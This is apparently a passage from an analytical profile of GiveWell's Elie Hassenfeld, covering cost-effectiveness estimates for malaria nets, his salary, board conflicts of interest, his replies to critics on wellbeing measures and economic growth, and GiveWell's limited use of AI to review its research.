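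Suppose that nets for 10,000 people cost $23,200, or $2.32 per person, and that 20 of those people would die of malaria without them. If the nets prevent half of the deaths, they save 10 lives. If another funder would have supplied half of the nets anyway, the grant saves only 5. The cost per life saved is then $4,640, or 2,000 times the cost per person. In a district with a quarter as many malaria deaths, the same nets would cost $18,560 per life saved. These figures are invented, apart from the $2.32.

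Real differences between places can be just as large. When GiveWell studied net campaigns in four African countries in 2024, it estimated the malaria death rate among children aged 1 to 59 months at 0.26 percent in Zambia and 1.11 percent in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its estimates of the grant's cost-effectiveness ranged from 9 to 19 times the benchmark, depending on location.

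GiveWell's largest grant is $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving paid $212 million of it. GiveWell expects the grant to provide 92 million nets, half of which people would not otherwise have received, and to avert about 67,000 deaths. This works out at $3 per net, $6 per additional net and about $4,100 per death averted.

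The last figure covers only this grant's share of the costs. GiveWell is paying about 30 percent of the expected cost of distributing the nets and expects the Global Fund to pay most of the rest. That may partly explain why a net looks cheaper there than in Nigeria.

### Pay and board ties

As GiveWell grew, its board raised Hassenfeld's salary from $175,000 in 2016 to $433,800 by 2025. The largest increase, 29 percent, brought it to $400,000 in 2022.

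In spring 2025 a consultant compared Hassenfeld's pay with that of chief executives at 23 similar organizations. His base salary was at the 48th percentile, but his total pay of $473,063, including benefits, was at the 26th, largely because GiveWell does not contribute to employees' retirement savings.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of peers, because foundations pay more than other nonprofits and GiveWell resembles both. Hassenfeld's base salary was at the 61st percentile among the nonprofits but the 14th among the foundations. The consultant found no clear formula for choosing peers and relied partly on judgment. GiveWell's chief of staff, whose job is to support Hassenfeld, supervised the consultant's work.

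The review suggested a raise of zero to 20 percent, which would take the salary to $520,560 at most. The consultant advised staying toward the lower end that year, and the review warned that donors might dislike a large raise. The board was due to consider the matter in October 2025, but the later records cited here do not give its decision.

The board also has close ties to GiveWell's largest funder. Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, is one of GiveWell's eight directors. Another, Norma Altshuler, leads Coefficient Giving's work on aid policy. Hassenfeld is also a director, and GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), updated in May 2025, lists him as a member of Open Philanthropy's board of managers. That entry was still online in April 2026, but it used the funder's old name, so it is weak evidence that he still holds the seat. If he does, three of GiveWell's eight directors also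 hold positions at Coefficient Giving.

Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, was still on GiveWell's board in November 2026. The disclosures describe a conflict of interest involving Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl, whose organizations receive GiveWell grants. Shah, who was GiveWell's managing director from 2020 to 2022, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Bahl runs the charity Evidence Action. As of February 2025, both were trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose some of the company's directors, though not Amodei.

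Amodei therefore takes no part in GiveWell board decisions about Shah, Bahl or their organizations. The published rule does not cover decisions by GiveWell's staff, who approve most grants without a board vote.

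## Talks, interviews and replies to critics

Since 2020, Hassenfeld has explained GiveWell's reasoning in several long recorded interviews. They are good evidence of what he argues and when, but he was speaking off the cuff, often to admirers. Klein, for example, told listeners that he contributes to GiveWell every year.

### Why charities do not look for their own failures

Hassenfeld now attributes the lack of self-assessment he complained of in 2015 mainly to incentives. He told Klein in December 2025 that people who run an organization want it to succeed, so they find it very hard to look for evidence that it should not receive money. Someone who runs a wasteful food program will not conclude that it should close. Hassenfeld considers this understandable and does not accuse them of dishonesty.

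Hassenfeld said on Rational Reminder in 2025 that donors do not use the services they pay for, so they cannot punish failure as buyers of a bad iPhone would. A program that does little can therefore keep receiving money while an excellent one stays short of funds.

In the 2022 Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Why it's so hard to have confidence that charities are doing good*, Hassenfeld explained why donors rarely demand evidence from charities. People who give $100 to Save the Children do not ask for it. Governments and large foundations do, but only about the projects they pay for, so nobody adds up the results of the whole organization. Even donors who care about results hesitate to burden a short-staffed charity, and money spent on evaluation is not available for the program. Hassenfeld spent a week in 2009 going through the websites of 300 charities. He could remember only a few charities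 from those years that tried to give a technical account of their overall impact.

By 2025 Hassenfeld thought the situation had improved, partly because GiveWell now directs enough money to give charities a reason to share their data. Large grants also give charities a reason to please GiveWell. He told Rational Reminder that some organizations had spent days preparing a long report after a single call. He hopes charities will be truthful because they expect to deal with GiveWell again, and GiveWell checks afterward what happened to the money.

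GiveWell has a similar problem. It needs donors to trust its research but, as Hassenfeld concedes, there is no external measure of how good that research is. His answer is to publish the reasoning, invite criticism and keep measuring. His favorite example is No Lean Season, a program that paid people in rural Bangladesh to look for work in cities during the hungry months before harvest. Randomized trials had found large benefits, and GiveWell made it a top charity. But the trials had covered perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 people at a time and the program was to reach 100,000, so GiveWell supported another trial at that scale. It found no net increase in migration, and the program closed.

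### Comparing across causes

The second obstacle Hassenfeld described to Klein is that people who deliver food aid are not thinking about whether the same money would do more good if spent on malaria vaccines. Donors can ask that question, and Hassenfeld thinks they should.

GiveWell's early research convinced Hassenfeld that some donations do far more good than others. A place in a New York charter school cost $1,000 to $2,000 a year, while a few thousand dollars spent overseas could prevent a young child's death. In 2022 he told Clearer Thinking that, as a rough estimate, helping the world's poorest people instead of poor Americans might multiply the good a donation does by 100, and choosing the best programs for them might multiply it by another 10. The factor of 100 is based on incomes. A gift of $100 doubles the income of someone who lives on $100 a year but adds only 1 percent to an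 income of $10,000. This loose figure assumes that equal percentage gains in income do equal good.

A donor who compares causes also needs to weigh different benefits against each other, which GiveWell does using what it calls moral weights. Hassenfeld said in 2025 that GiveWell values preventing the death of a child under five as much as doubling the incomes of 100 families for a year. If a health program prevents one such death for $5,000, an income program is at least as cost-effective only if it can double a family's income for a year for $50 or less. If GiveWell valued the child's life at 50 doublings instead, that limit would be $100.

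These weights have changed, and Hassenfeld has never claimed much confidence in them. In March 2020 he told Nathan Labenz, in *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld*, that GiveWell's early method of taking the median of its staff's answers was "obviously problematic". By 2022 GiveWell had been moving toward valuing health more for about ten years, as it surveyed donors, read academic studies and paid researchers to question people in Kenya and Ghana. In 2025 he told Rational Reminder that the weights were the part of GiveWell's work people were most likely to disagree with.

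He has also changed his mind about how to handle that doubt. In 2022 he rejected the idea of reserving part of GiveWell's money for income programs, because if health programs did more good, GiveWell would be "leaving utility on the table". Three years later he said that GiveWell would direct some money to livelihoods programs, which aim to raise poor people's incomes, even though they might not be competitive under its weights. His reason was that GiveWell would otherwise never learn about these programs because of an uncertain number. In 2026 GiveWell described a growing livelihoods portfolio. It was testing variations of cash transfers and exploring "graduation" programs, which combine several kinds of help to lift very poor households out of poverty.

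### Numbers and judgment

Hassenfeld values cost-effectiveness estimates because they force GiveWell to compare its options. But when asked in a 2022 Clearer Thinking interview whether quantification sometimes goes too far, he said it "definitely" does.

Hassenfeld had learned that an estimate made in the first week nearly always drops over the next few months. A program may have 50 steps that all need to work, and researchers making a quick calculation assume that they do. For example, a researcher might apply a vaccine's benefit to all deaths of young children. Hassenfeld believed that about half of those deaths came in the first month of life, before many vaccination programs begin. If so, that mistake would double the estimated benefit.

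He therefore asks whether there is a simple case for a grant without the model, and whether GiveWell would still make it if the numbers did not exist. He told Rational Reminder that GiveWell would not treat two programs costing $4,900 and $5,100 per death averted as meaningfully different. It would have to choose between them on other grounds.

GiveWell's numbers also depend on judgment. Deworming pills are very cheap, and one trial linked them to much higher incomes years later. In 2022 Hassenfeld thought the true effect was probably not that big, but he still supported the bet because GiveWell treats a 10 percent chance of a benefit of 100 as equal to a certain benefit of 10. In 2023 he said that GiveWell multiplied one deworming result by 0.1, a figure that doesn't come from any study, to account for its doubts about the result.

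Hassenfeld admitted in 2022 that many donors wrongly thought GiveWell recommended only programs it was confident in, and that GiveWell had let this impression persist. None of the four top charities he named in 2025 was listed for deworming.

Vitamin A supplements are a more recent case. In an April 2026 podcast with Hassenfeld, GiveWell explained that trials, mostly 30 to 40 years old, had found that the supplements reduced deaths among young children by 19 percent on average. It expects a reduction of only 1 to 11 percent in the places it models today. It still rated its latest grant at 25 times its benchmark because it had chosen the locations carefully. GiveWell also makes grants to reduce such doubts. Its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026) reports 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, made specifically to inform later decisions.

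### Should GiveWell measure wellbeing directly?

Hassenfeld discussed GiveWell's critics most fully in *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell’s approach* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The first critique came from the Happier Lives Institute, a smaller charity evaluator.

The institute argues that health and income matter because they make people's lives go better, so an evaluator should measure wellbeing directly. Its unit is the WELLBY, one point of self-reported wellbeing on a ten-point scale for one year. Using a single unit means an evaluator doesn't have to invent an exchange rate between saving lives and raising incomes. Measuring wellbeing may also capture suffering that income and mortality figures miss. The institute recommended StrongMinds, which runs group therapy for women with depression in Uganda. Depression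 is very bad for wellbeing, one facilitator can support many women, and the institute thinks their families benefit too.

Hassenfeld agreed that wellbeing matters and said he would like GiveWell to take it into account. He had reservations because deaths are easier to measure than feelings, and because some donors do not think survey answers measure what they value. He wanted donors with different values to be able to choose, since GiveWell was not trying to be "particularly good philosophically".

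He thought the disagreement about StrongMinds was mostly about evidence. Women in a trial know whether they received therapy, and those who did may report fewer symptoms because they think they should. GiveWell therefore multiplied the measured effect by 0.8. It also multiplied by 0.75 because a large program is hard to run as carefully as a trial. In one study of malaria nets, for example, researchers visited homes at four in the morning to check that people were sleeping under their nets, which no ordinary program would do. As far as Hassenfeld knew, the institute made neither adjustment.

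Together the two adjustments reduce the benefit by 40 percent. Hassenfeld's personal guess was that StrongMinds did one to two times as much good as cash transfers, though some colleagues would have doubled that. Without the adjustments, his guess would rise to between 1.7 and 3.3 times cash, still far below the roughly 10 times that GiveWell then required. The adjustments alone therefore cannot explain why GiveWell did not recommend StrongMinds. He also mentioned a dispute about how much a woman's recovery helps her family, but did not go through it. He admitted that he had "very little sense" of how large the first adjustment should be.

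The institute also argues that improving lives may do more good than extending them if many of the people whom malaria nets protect have hard lives. Suppose that 3 out of 10 is the point at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Saving someone who would rate their life at 4 then adds one WELLBY a year, the same as raising another person's wellbeing by one point.

Hassenfeld found this deeply counterintuitive, because it implies that a large share of people in poor countries would rather be dead. He wanted to hear from those people before accepting it. He recalled, though he wasn't sure, that GiveWell had set the neutral point at 0.5, but he gave no evidence that 0.5 was the right value. With that neutral point, saving the person at 4 would add 3.5 WELLBYs a year instead of one. The choice of neutral point changes the result far more than the adjustments for StrongMinds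 do.

The institute had already changed GiveWell's mind on a smaller matter, the benefits of deworming. GiveWell had assumed these stayed constant, while the institute noticed that they seemed to fade over time. Hassenfeld did not accept the institute's main conclusion, but said GiveWell would have sent a few million dollars elsewhere if it had made the correction earlier.

GiveWell has since worked to gather more information from people who live where its programs run, and Hassenfeld discussed this work in a GiveWell podcast, *Testing Our Assumptions through Local Insights*. GiveWell also funds some programs that mainly improve lives, such as treatment for clubfoot, which disables children but does not kill them. It still used moral weights to compare clubfoot treatment with other programs.

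### Should GiveWell pursue economic growth?

The second critique was Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead's *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020). "Randomistas" are development economists who rely on randomized trials. Hillebrandt and Halstead argue that countries escape poverty mainly by becoming more productive. Britain grew rich before anyone ran trials of health programs, and China's growth lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. A donor who slightly improved a poor country's chance of such growth, perhaps by funding economic research or advocacy, might do more good than one who pays for bed nets.

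They support this with a calculation that the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, read out to Hassenfeld. The world's economists cost about $6 billion, and China's faster growth after 1977 was worth $14 trillion. They say 50 years of economics would have beaten the graduation approach even if it had done nothing except make China's change of strategy 4 percentage points more likely.

If the $6 billion is a yearly cost, 50 years of economics cost $300 billion. Four percent of $14 trillion is $560 billion, or almost $1.90 for each dollar spent.

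Hassenfeld conceded that GiveWell had not looked hard enough. It had spoken several times with Lant Pritchett, an economist who champions the growth argument, and considered some organizations without becoming optimistic about any. He said an ideal GiveWell would have spent a year on the question or paid Hillebrandt and Halstead to do so.

He still had three objections: economists disagree about which policies work; the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and many think tanks already work on growth; and pushing a country toward the wrong policy could do serious harm. He also noted that an extra dollar matters less as people get richer, so adding up dollars of output overstates the benefit. He was not sure what to make of the $14 trillion. Basic medical discoveries have also had enormous effects, but a donor can't work out from that what to fund next.

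Wiblin replied that some mistakes, such as causing hyperinflation, are well understood. Hassenfeld thought the countries making them would be the hardest to influence, because their leaders probably did not have the population's interests at heart. Wiblin also suggested that 70 or 80 percent of development economists might agree on some reforms. Hassenfeld said he did not know enough to give a substantive answer.

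His second objection is the weakest. He said elsewhere in the interview that malaria also has large funders, yet GiveWell directs more money to malaria than to any other disease. Disagreement among economists is not decisive either, because GiveWell accepts long odds when the possible benefit is large enough. GiveWell would need to estimate those odds, and Hassenfeld offered no estimate. The risk of harm is harder to dismiss, because a national policy can hurt millions of people who never agreed to it.

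He had been more hopeful three years earlier, in *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld*. GiveWell then had growth on its agenda and was starting with public health laws, such as limits on lead paint and alcohol, as an easier way into policy. GiveWell has taken poor people's incomes more seriously in its livelihoods work since 2025, but that work does not test the critics' main claim. Cash transfers and graduation programs help individual households, and Hillebrandt and Halstead used the graduation approach as their example of what growth policy should beat.

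### Harms from recommended programs

The philosopher Leif Wenar argued in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (Wired, 2024) that GiveWell tells donors how many lives its recommended programs may save, but too little about the people those programs may harm.

Hassenfeld's remarks on harm are more general and do not address Wenar. In 2023 he said that GiveWell always tries to adjust its estimates for "offsetting impacts". In 2025 he told Rational Reminder that giving had a history of doing a lot of good and "sometimes doing some harm". Adjusting an estimate does not fully answer the criticism. If a program saves 100 people and kills one, and GiveWell reports 99 lives saved, donors will not know that anyone died.

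### Effective altruism, the long-term future and AI

Hassenfeld now puts more distance between GiveWell and effective altruism. In March 2020 he called effective altruism a community "which I'm very proud to be a part of". In a 2025 Rational Reminder interview, he was asked about Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive who had been one of the movement's main donors. He said GiveWell was older than the movement and had never fully adopted it as an identity, which he thought had protected GiveWell from the scandal. About $1.5 million connected with Bankman-Fried had reached recommended charities through GiveWell, which returned the money to the bankruptcy estate. Hassenfeld has also disavowed some of his early writing that did not take animal welfare seriously.

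Hassenfeld has said little publicly about AI risk. In *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld* he named humanity's long-term future among several "exceptionally valuable" causes, and was glad that other groups worked on them because this let GiveWell concentrate on what it did best. In 2023, when Wiblin contrasted the launch of the AI model GPT-4 with child malnutrition, Hassenfeld agreed that "the world is a crazy place" and went on to talk about poverty. He discussed AI as a research tool in an August 2026 podcast with his colleague Alex Cohen. According to GiveWell's summary, an AI model working under human oversight can catch errors in cost-effectiveness estimates that staff used to find through tedious review, but AI has been less successful at finding weaknesses in the research. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes one such attempt, in which staff told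 a model to produce 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether each was new, and keep the best 15.
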